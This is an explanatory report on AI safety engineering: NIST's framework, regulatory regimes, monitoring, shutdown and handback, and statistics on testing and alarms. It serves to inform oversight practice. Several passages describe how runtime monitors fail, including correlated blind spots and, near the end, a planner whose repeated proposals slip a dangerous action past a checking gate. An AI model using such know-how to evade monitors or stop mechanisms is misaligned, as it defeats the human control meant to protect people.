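# Keeping AI Systems Safe for Life, Health, Property and the Environment: Simulation, Monitoring, Shutdown and Handback to Humans

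## What NIST means by a safe AI system

AI systems steer cars, read medical scans and help run factories and power grids, so a fault in one can injure people, damage property or pollute a river. AI safety in this physical sense means keeping such harm rare. Most of its methods come from older branches of engineering. People test the system before use, monitor it while it runs, and keep a way to shut it down or take over from it.

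The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a common reference for AI safety work in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published it in January 2023. The framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Section 3.2, part of NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines safety to mean that an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", bring about a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took this wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The framework's definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness come from the same document.

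NIST's definition concerns danger, which can exist without harm. A driverless taxi that drives through deep water fails the definition even if its passenger is unharmed. An operator who counts only injuries is therefore measuring something narrower than safety as NIST defines it.

The most important phrase in the definition is "under defined conditions". A claim that a system is safe is incomplete until it specifies those conditions, such as the roads, weather, users and inputs. They make up the system's operating domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to work. The safety claim is then that the system does not reach a dangerous state in any situation within that domain. The claim does not cover situations outside the domain, so an accident there does not refute it.

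A developer can make the claim easier to support by shrinking D, for example to dry streets at noon. In the extreme case, a system that is never switched on counts as perfectly safe. Other parts of the NIST framework address what happens outside D. Under robustness, NIST asks that a system keep potential harm to people low even in an unexpected setting, and one of the framework's outcomes, Measure 2.6, is that the system fails safely beyond its limits. The developer therefore still has to consider what happens when the system leaves D, even though the safety claim doesn't extend that far.

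### A driverless taxi at a flooded road

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis. Its engineers have defined the operating domain: certain mapped streets, speeds up to 40 miles an hour, day and night, moderate rain, and no standing water above kerb height. One evening a storm floods an underpass. The car's sensors detect a flat, dark surface but provide little information about its depth.

The company could have learned something about that underpass months earlier. In a simulation, engineers run the driving software on virtual streets and can flood as many of them as they like without risk to anyone. In-domain testing puts the real car on the real streets, or somewhere similar, with real water, but the testers must wait for a storm or recreate its conditions. In silent mode, also called shadow mode, the software runs on live sensor data while a person drives, and engineers record what it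 would have done without letting it control the car.

Test results can become unreliable even if nothing in the car changes. If a drain clogs over the winter, ordinary rain can flood an underpass that stayed dry in every test. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier results unreliable.

The company depends on a monitor at the water's edge. A monitor is a component or team that watches the running system and raises an alarm when its inputs, outputs or results leave set bounds. To protect anyone, the alarm has to trigger a fallback, which is whatever the car does by itself to reach a safe state, a condition with acceptably low risk. For most trouble on the road, the safe state is a stop out of traffic. Here the car must also stop on dry ground, because a car stopped in rising water is not in a safe state. Runtime assurance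 is a design in which a monitor simple enough for engineers to verify watches the complex driving software and switches to a trusted backup before the car becomes unsafe.

Shutdown means ending the system's operation, either automatically or by a person's command. It is different from the safe state, though the two are easily confused. Cutting power to the driving computer at 40 miles an hour leaves a moving car with nobody steering, but shutting down the fleet for the night is sensible once every car has parked.

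Handback is the return of control to a human. When someone is in the driver's seat, a safe handback depends heavily on the takeover time, which runs from the system's request to that person's first control action. The taxi has no one in the driver's seat, and its passenger may be asleep or may not know how to drive. The company can send an employee to drive the car away or rely on remote assistance, in which a person outside the car gives advice or makes a decision, for instance that the car should turn round. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all these safeguards.

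### From three practices to the framework's outcomes

In one sentence of section 3.2, NIST names three groups of practices: rigorous simulation and in-domain testing; real-time monitoring; and the ability to shut down a system, modify it or have a human intervene when it deviates from what people intended or expected. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives more detail, listing outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each outcome describes a condition that an organisation should bring about but does not specify how.

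Under Measure 2.3, which covers testing, the organisation measures the system's performance and demonstrates it for conditions similar to those of deployment, though NIST does not specify how similar. The measurement can be qualitative, so an expert's written judgement about floods could arguably satisfy Measure 2.3 as well as a thousand simulated floods. Under Measure 2.5, the organisation also records how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. For the taxi, it might record that the results hold in heavy rain but that standing water was never tested.

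Measure 2.4 covers monitoring of the system and its components in production. Manage 4.1 turns that monitoring into a plan that also includes input from users and others, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and decommissioning (the permanent retirement of a system). This breadth is useful because a resident who has watched the underpass flood can report a clogged drain that no sensor on the taxi can detect in dry weather.

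Measure 2.6 is the closest to an overall test of safety. Under this measure, the organisation evaluates the system regularly for safety risks and demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its "knowledge limits". The safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times for failures.

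Measure 2.6 sets a softer standard than the definition in section 3.2. The definition requires that a system not lead to danger at all, while Measure 2.6 allows some danger within a tolerance. Only the softer standard is usable for systems that move among people, since no car on a public road could meet the absolute one.

The clause about knowledge limits is hard to satisfy because the system must detect, while operating, when it has reached them. Under another outcome, Map 2.2, the organisation documents those limits, but documentation doesn't ensure that the car will detect them. The taxi fails safely at the underpass only if some component detects that the water's depth is unknown. If the software classifies black water as wet asphalt with high confidence, the car passes its limits without triggering an alarm.

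Under Manage 2.4, mechanisms must exist, and people must know their responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. NIST's Playbook, an online companion, suggests actions for each outcome. In its *Manage* part, "supersede" means bypass, and the action may apply to a model, a component or the entire system. The taxi company could bypass only the water classifier, using a plain rule that closes every underpass to its cars in heavy rain, and keep the rest of the service running.

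NIST gives five occasions for such a step:

- the system has reached the end of its lifetime;
- its risks exceed the tolerance;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible mitigation would fall short of law, regulation or accepted norms;
- monitoring has revealed an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

A storm that is filling underpasses faster than engineers can correct the software is a case of the last kind.

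The suggested actions for Manage 2.4 begin before any emergency, with regular reviews of bypass procedures, backup systems and the incident thresholds that activate them. The organisation also works out the upstream and downstream effects of switching something off, because a shutdown can itself cause harm. For example, a company that withdraws several hundred taxis during a storm leaves people stranded. After a shutdown, the organisation preserves material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, looks for the root cause, and sets criteria for putting an updated component back into service. It retires components that it cannot bring up to those criteria, but keeps them.

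Other Playbook entries are relevant to the evidence that Measure 2.6 calls for. NIST suggests evaluating a system before deployment in conditions like those of its use, holding red-teaming exercises (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) at regular intervals, and sharing near misses with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems. For risks that nobody had identified, it suggests monitoring continually and checking that the procedures for deactivating the system are in place. These precautions matter because NIST asks organisations to document residual risk, which it defines as the sum of all unmitigated risks, but an organisation can only document risks that it has thought of.

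### What the text leaves to the user

NIST sets no numerical targets for these outcomes and leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement. This is reasonable because one framework has to serve a hospital, a bank and a taxi company, but it means that two companies could both follow the framework and put cars on the road that differ greatly in safety.

The largest gap is in risk tolerance, which each organisation determines and documents for itself under Map 1.5. People who bear much of the risk, such as pedestrians and other drivers, are not guaranteed a say in setting it. NIST provides for consulting affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance may conclude that it has little need to consult them. Independence is similarly flexible, because Measure 1.3 can be met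 with either assessors from outside the organisation or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

NIST also does not specify how much testing to do. It gives no mileage, number of simulated floods or required level of statistical confidence, though it does ask for measures of uncertainty alongside the results.

The monitor also needs an alarm threshold. If a trace of water triggers the alarm, taxis will stop for puddles and block the street, perhaps in front of an ambulance, but if only an unmistakable flood does, some will drive into floodwater. NIST treats such thresholds as part of the organisation's monitoring procedures and does not propose values.

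These choices depend on one another. For example, the time the monitor has to respond depends on the taxi's speed. Suppose the taxi's sensors can detect the water from 60 metres away and the car brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, that is 30 metres. The car covers the remaining 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, which is the time available for the monitor to raise its alarm and the fallback to begin. At 40 miles an hour, braking takes 53 metres, which leaves about 0.4 seconds. A monitor that needs one second is therefore fast enough at 30 miles an hour but too slow at 40. The company can build a faster monitor or write a lower speed into the operating domain. NIST mentions limits on the speed of autonomous vehicles as a possible safety measure.

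In some sectors, existing standards and rules already set some of these values. NIST advises organisations to take cues from transportation and healthcare and to align with existing standards there. Binding rules also apply to some products, even where the framework leaves the choice open.

### The framework's status in 2026

The framework and the Playbook are both voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as they find useful. Both are due to change. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST expected to hold a formal review with outside input no later than 2028, but a revision began sooner. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation,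 to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those subjects appears in the definition of safety or in the outcomes discussed here, so it is plausible, though not certain, that the definition and outcomes will survive the revision intact.

NIST is also preparing a profile, a field-specific version of the framework, for critical infrastructure. In a concept note of 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements that the profile will address. Graceful degradation means that a system under strain loses functions step by step instead of all at once. Their examples include robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, optimisation software that alerts human supervisors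 as it degrades, and a plant monitoring system whose operators watch for changes in the environment outside "verified regions of validity". Such a region is close to an operating domain, with the added condition that someone has verified its limits.

That is more specific than section 3.2 and closer to what an engineer could build, but it is still a list of intentions without thresholds. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that the adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks. Separately, NIST, NSA and CISA have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents in training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

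Work on the profile has moved more slowly. On 30 September 2026, NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the concept note but no draft of the profile. The page took its present name after an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to use that term for the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST still describes the revised framework as in progress.

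## What rules require and what organisations report

NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds, so a company that wants to know its legal duties has to look elsewhere. Six sets of rules and guidance turn testing, monitoring and stopping into more specific expectations:

- the EU AI Act, a general law of 2024 with its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems;
- two United Nations texts on automated driving systems;
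- predetermined change control plans for medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises;
- Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for brokers with direct access to a stock exchange;
- guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs plants and utilities, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad;
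- a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

### Which duties apply yet

The SEC rule has the longest record. Brokers have had to comply with it since 2011, whether an AI model, a simpler algorithm or a person generates the orders.

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead describe its planned changes in advance and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without a new submission. These plans are optional, and some manufacturers use them.

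The high-risk duties of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the running of water or power supplies. For AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, which come under separate type-approval law that requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which set criteria for virtual test tools and list the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles on the road.

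On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the software vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes them as the same technical requirements with two legal routes. The global technical regulation has no domestic force until a country writes it into its own law, which the United States "almost certainly will not" do, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. UN Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

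Sources give conflicting dates for when this begins. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the expected entry into force about a month away. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July is the better authority, and it gives a slower timetable for Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect at the end of January 2027.

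The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is voluntary. The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 creates no enforceable standards, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. However, Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to it when they review a bank. US regulators also used the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), on conventional models, to announce a request for information on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents, so further guidance or rules may follow.

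| Regime | Testing | Monitoring | Stop, fallback or handback | Numbers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before sale, against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Provider follows a monitoring plan; deployer watches use and keeps logs | Stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Logs for six months; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
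| UN rules on automated driving | Simulation, track and road tests within a safety case | Reports of safety-relevant events; data recorder in the vehicle | Vehicle reaches a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody takes over | No quantitative performance thresholds | Adopted by WP.29; Regulation 185 not in force before the end of January 2027 |
| FDA change plans | Each planned change, against criteria in the plan | As the plan sets out | Maker withholds a change that fails its test | Specific to each device | In use; optional |
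| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yearly review of the broker's controls | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Automatic block on orders beyond set limits | Broker sets the limits | In force |
| CISA and partners | Trials away from the live process | Checks for anomalies and drift | Failsafe and human control | None | Voluntary |
| OCC framework | Repeated tests, including hostile inputs | Performance monitoring | Circuit breakers, kill switches, human intervention | Four risk tiers without fixed controls | Resource for examiners |

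### Testing before use

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must test it before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. For example, the provider of software that controls chlorine dosing at a waterworks would have to decide how often a wrong dose is tolerable and write the figure down before running the tests. This requirement is stricter than NIST's Measure 2.3, which does not require numbers. Setting the threshold first also makes it harder for a provider to pick one that its results happen to meet.

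The figure still comes from the provider. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but neither article gives a value. Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a waterworks could at least compare two products.

For automated driving, the central document is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Manufacturers must also show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. Sidley notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A safety management system supports the safety case. It covers the vehicle from development through use on the road, and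 independent auditors review it periodically.

The manufacturer must also describe the operating domain: the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. NIST asks for much the same information, but no authority reads it before a vehicle goes into service.

The rules are less clear about how safe the vehicle must be. The draft that Sidley quotes includes an absolute provision that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it has no quantitative performance requirements. According to UN News, the system must match or exceed a competent human driver, though people could dispute who counts as competent and over how many miles. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports collected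 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A guidance document on interpreting the rules was still before WP.29 in November, and GlobalAutoRegs gives March as the expected month for a vote.

This approach is reasonable because developers can tune a car to pass a fixed test course, and no list of manoeuvres could cover every street. But as with NIST's framework, levels of risk can differ between companies. Much also depends on how thoroughly the approval authority examines the argument, and a small authority may not challenge a large manufacturer very hard.

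The FDA's plans come closest to a binding number. A plan describes the modifications, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a company wanted to retrain its scan-reading software on images from a new scanner, for example, the protocol would specify the test data and the minimum share of tumours that the retrained version must detect. If the new version fell short, the company would record the failure and not release that version. The FDA sets no minimum for all devices, but a company can use the shortcut only if it meets the minimum in its own plan.

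Retraining can change a model's behaviour after the first round of tests, and so can updates from the outside suppliers that many banks buy their models from. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when outputs vary from run to run, or when a new prompt or a supplier's update alters the system. The OCC therefore encourages tests for changing behaviour, hostile inputs and different responses to similar prompts, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

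### Monitoring in service

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

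Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These reports could protect a second town that uses the same dosing software, but they come much too late for the first, which depends on a monitor that reacts within minutes.

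The UN driving rules have a similar reporting duty. Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Each vehicle also carries a data recorder. A proposed amendment of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require it to store images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. A taxi at 30 miles an hour covers about 94 metres in seven seconds. In the earlier example of the flooded underpass, the car's sensors could first detect the water from 60 metres away, so investigators could see its approach from well before that point.

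The OCC recognises that an AI system may take harmful actions while running normally in the technical sense. A dashboard of response times, for example, would not reveal that a payment agent was sending money to the wrong accounts. US brokers guard against this partly by sending immediate reports of executed trades to their surveillance staff. The EU's separate rules on algorithmic trading set a rare numerical limit for real-time monitoring, requiring a firm's system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

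### Stopping the system or handing it back

Article 14 of the AI Act has the most explicit stop duty of the six regimes. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Reaching a safe state is the demanding part, because if an operator simply cut the power to the chlorine pumps, the waterworks might send out untreated water. A better stop procedure would switch the pumps to a fixed rate and call an engineer.

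The same article requires that overseers be able to override the system's output and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Critics argue that this kind of human oversight often fails in practice.

AUTOCRYPT reports that when a driving feature relies on a person to take over, the UN text requires the system to check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which corresponds to the safe state described earlier. A feature designed to work without such a person, as in the taxi, must reach that condition on its own. Under an older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds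 before it begins its stopping manoeuvre.

The amendment of May 2026 would also set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table entry on fallback to the mitigated risk condition. The deceleration can affect whether a monitor is fast enough. The taxi in the earlier example braked at 3 metres per second squared. If it braked at 4, it would stop from 40 miles an hour in 40 metres instead of 53. Its monitor would have 1.1 seconds to respond instead of 0.4, so a monitor that needs one second would be just fast enough instead of too slow.

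The SEC rule relies mostly on automatic checks to stop orders. A broker's checks must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would breach a credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests an error. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading program cannot bypass them. The checks resemble runtime assurance, except that they only block orders and have no trusted backup to trade in the program's place.

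The SEC rule does not mention a kill switch, but the EU's trading rules require "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. The SEC rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its trading losses in 2012, so the rule's requirements did not guarantee working controls.

Banks' AI agents can start transactions by themselves. The OCC distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where someone approves each action before it happens, from human-on-the-loop control, where someone watches an independent system and can step in. The choice depends on the action's consequences, the agent's autonomy and whether the bank can reverse the action. National Law Review adds that the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an action or halt the system, since merely clicking a button to approve offers little protection.

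The OCC bases the strength of controls more on consequences than on technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent with permission to initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Suggested safeguards include limits on how fast an agent can act, circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and fallback procedures that keep critical business running.

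CISA and its partners similarly advise operators of industrial plants to build in failsafes so that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and to keep people responsible for safety. They also advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these plants. The last recommendation is firmer than anything in the AI RMF, but both documents are only advisory.

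The six regimes contain few numbers, and most of those concern records and deadlines. Like NIST, none of the regimes sets a general limit on how often a system may endanger someone. The AI Act's high-risk duties and Regulation 185 have not begun to apply, so no one can yet show that they have reduced injuries.

### What organisations say they do

Legal texts set out what regulators require, but evidence of what companies do comes largely from surveys, workshops and the companies' own documents, and consists mostly of claims. The broadest recent source on monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87.

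The workshops drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. That adds up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and the papers into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operational: whether its infrastructure provides consistent service;
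- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its output is of high quality;
- security: whether it resists attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and directives;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

The report has no separate category for physical safety. A dosing error at a waterworks might come under functionality, while an operator who has stopped checking the doses would come under human factors. The report is also less directly applicable to a car or a pump controller because it focuses on generative AI, though it describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds of AI.

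Participants asked how to detect when drift has made a model stale. Rao and colleagues class this as a "barrier" (a known obstacle) rather than a "gap" (a neglected area). It is hard to detect that the inputs have changed, and finding out whether the change has made the outputs worse also requires correct answers to compare them with. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao's group cites, point out that such answers are often late, costly or unavailable. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient deteriorated, but if the model's prediction led doctors to change the treatment, the outcome may not show whether the prediction was right. Participants also called for agreed thresholds at which a deviation triggers a review or correction.

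A larger share of workshop comments than of published papers concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that researchers have neglected human factors. The gaps include how people change their behaviour as they use a system, what they intend, who they are, and how their reactions feed back into the system. Surveys may not fill these gaps, as one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

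Participants also lacked methods they could trust. They wanted standards to monitor against, and some did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Suitable measures vary by use, and detailed logs can expose private information. The most worrying comment for safety was that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". In some cases the developer cannot intervene at all. Participants described open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "impossible to retract".

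These findings are a useful list of problems, but they don't show how common the problems are. The organisers invited people who already work on monitoring, took notes instead of recording the sessions, and counted how often a subject came up. An organisation that does no monitoring would have had little reason to attend.

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients at risk of deteriorating. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local accuracy check.

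Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to have tested them, so the greater concern is hospitals that buy a model and may have no one able to evaluate it. The figures are self-reported, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick look at a few hundred records. The survey did not measure whether patients fared better at hospitals that had tested their models.

There is less evidence on shutting AI systems down. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that US bank examiners were asking whether banks had kill switches for their AI systems and who had the power to step in, but were not requiring a kill switch or a designated person. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, 72% of whom named "kill-switch protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures" as their least-prepared area.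 That area covers both shutdown and reporting, so the figure does not show that 72% of banks would struggle to shut down a faulty system. CIMCON also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for managing such risks.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examines public documentation for 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with little supervision. It names four that run autonomously without a documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that users build with n8n. Their developers may have built a stop button without describing it, but a customer has to know about the button to use it in an emergency. On some business platforms, the only documented options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an operator would have to shut down working agents to stop a faulty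 one.

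## What can be calculated or proved in advance

NIST and most regulators let companies choose the numbers, but a company can work out some consequences of its choices before a system goes into service. Simple formulas show how much testing would support a claimed failure rate, how many of a monitor's alarms would be false, and whether anyone could react in time. For some systems, engineers can also prove that a backup will take over before an accident becomes unavoidable. These results all depend on assumptions that may not hold in service.

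### Testing without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of causing a death in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. After n miles without a death, a tester can reject, at the usual 95% confidence level, any value of F that would have given such a record a chance of less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20, which is just under 3. The upper bound on F is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 miles without a death support a claim of at most one death per 1,000 miles.

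*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula is C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, n is 275 million failure-free miles, and the rule of three gives the same figure (3 divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing against the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes only 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months.

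The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a good car could easily fail the test. A car twice as safe as the human average would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Death rates take far longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take even more. If it were 20% safer, testers would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If it were 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years. Human drivers also improve in the meantime. The US rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million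 miles in 1994, compared with about 1.09 in these calculations.

Every software change weakens the claim, because an earlier version drove the miles without a death. Suppose the company with 100 test cars updates its software once a month. The fleet covers about 1.8 million miles between updates. Even if no one is killed, those miles alone show only that the new version causes at most 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. The company may argue that the old miles still count because the update affected only parking. That can be a good argument, but it depends on how well the engineers understand the change, and changes made by retraining a neural network are hard to understand.

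The formula also treats all miles as interchangeable. If one mile in a million is flooded, a test of 275 million miles includes only about 275 flooded miles. For those miles the bound is 3/275, or about one death every 92 miles. Cars with the same software also share the same flaws, so a single storm could endanger a whole fleet if it causes a kind of flood that was overlooked. A low average death rate also doesn't settle whether a car is acceptable. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a system safety mailing list whose author also wrote the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, argues that it also matters whether the technology shifts risk from some people to others or drives negligently.

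Simulation can reduce the mileage a company has to drive on real roads if the simulated results match real ones, but the company still has to monitor the car in service.

### Alarms for rare failures

When dangerous decisions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 decision in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of dangerous decisions (its sensitivity) and 1% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). In 10 million decisions, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 100,098 alarms are right, or about 1 in 1,000.

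If p is the share of decisions that are dangerous, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Because the rate of dangerous decisions, p, is so small, improving the sensitivity, s, hardly helps. Raising s to 100% would add only one correct alarm to the 99. For half of the alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate, f, to about 1 in 100,000, which is roughly equal to p.

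People tend to overlook this effect, an error psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson pointed out the problem in 2000 for software that detects intruders in computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false-alarm rate at around 1 in 100 for most machine-learning detectors and 1 in 1,000 for rare exceptions. The problem also affects software that looks for structural damage in images, according to *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024).

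A second monitor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the system raises an alarm only when both monitors do, sensitivity falls slightly, to 98%, but the false-alarm rate drops to 1 in 10,000, and about 1 alarm in 11 is right. If three monitors must all raise it, about 9 alarms in 10 are right. If the system instead raises an alarm when either of two monitors does, it misses only 1 dangerous decision in 10,000 but almost doubles the number of false alarms.

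It is hard to make monitors independent, because they often share a camera, training data or a blind spot. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from low sun that triggers every monitor on the car. However many monitors the company adds, the combined false-alarm rate cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, and no more than about 1 alarm in 100 will be correct. A radar that low sun does not affect would therefore help more than several extra camera monitors.

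The more often a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it checks a safe journey 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. For this reason, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk over a whole sequence of checks. A company that measures the risk per check can get a much lower figure for the same monitor.

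Retries can also let dangerous actions through. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), considers a gate that checks each action proposed by a learned planner. The gate admits a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the planner keeps proposing actions until one passes. If every proposal is dangerous and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. Correlation can help here, because retrying would add no risk if the gate gave the same answer to every proposal.

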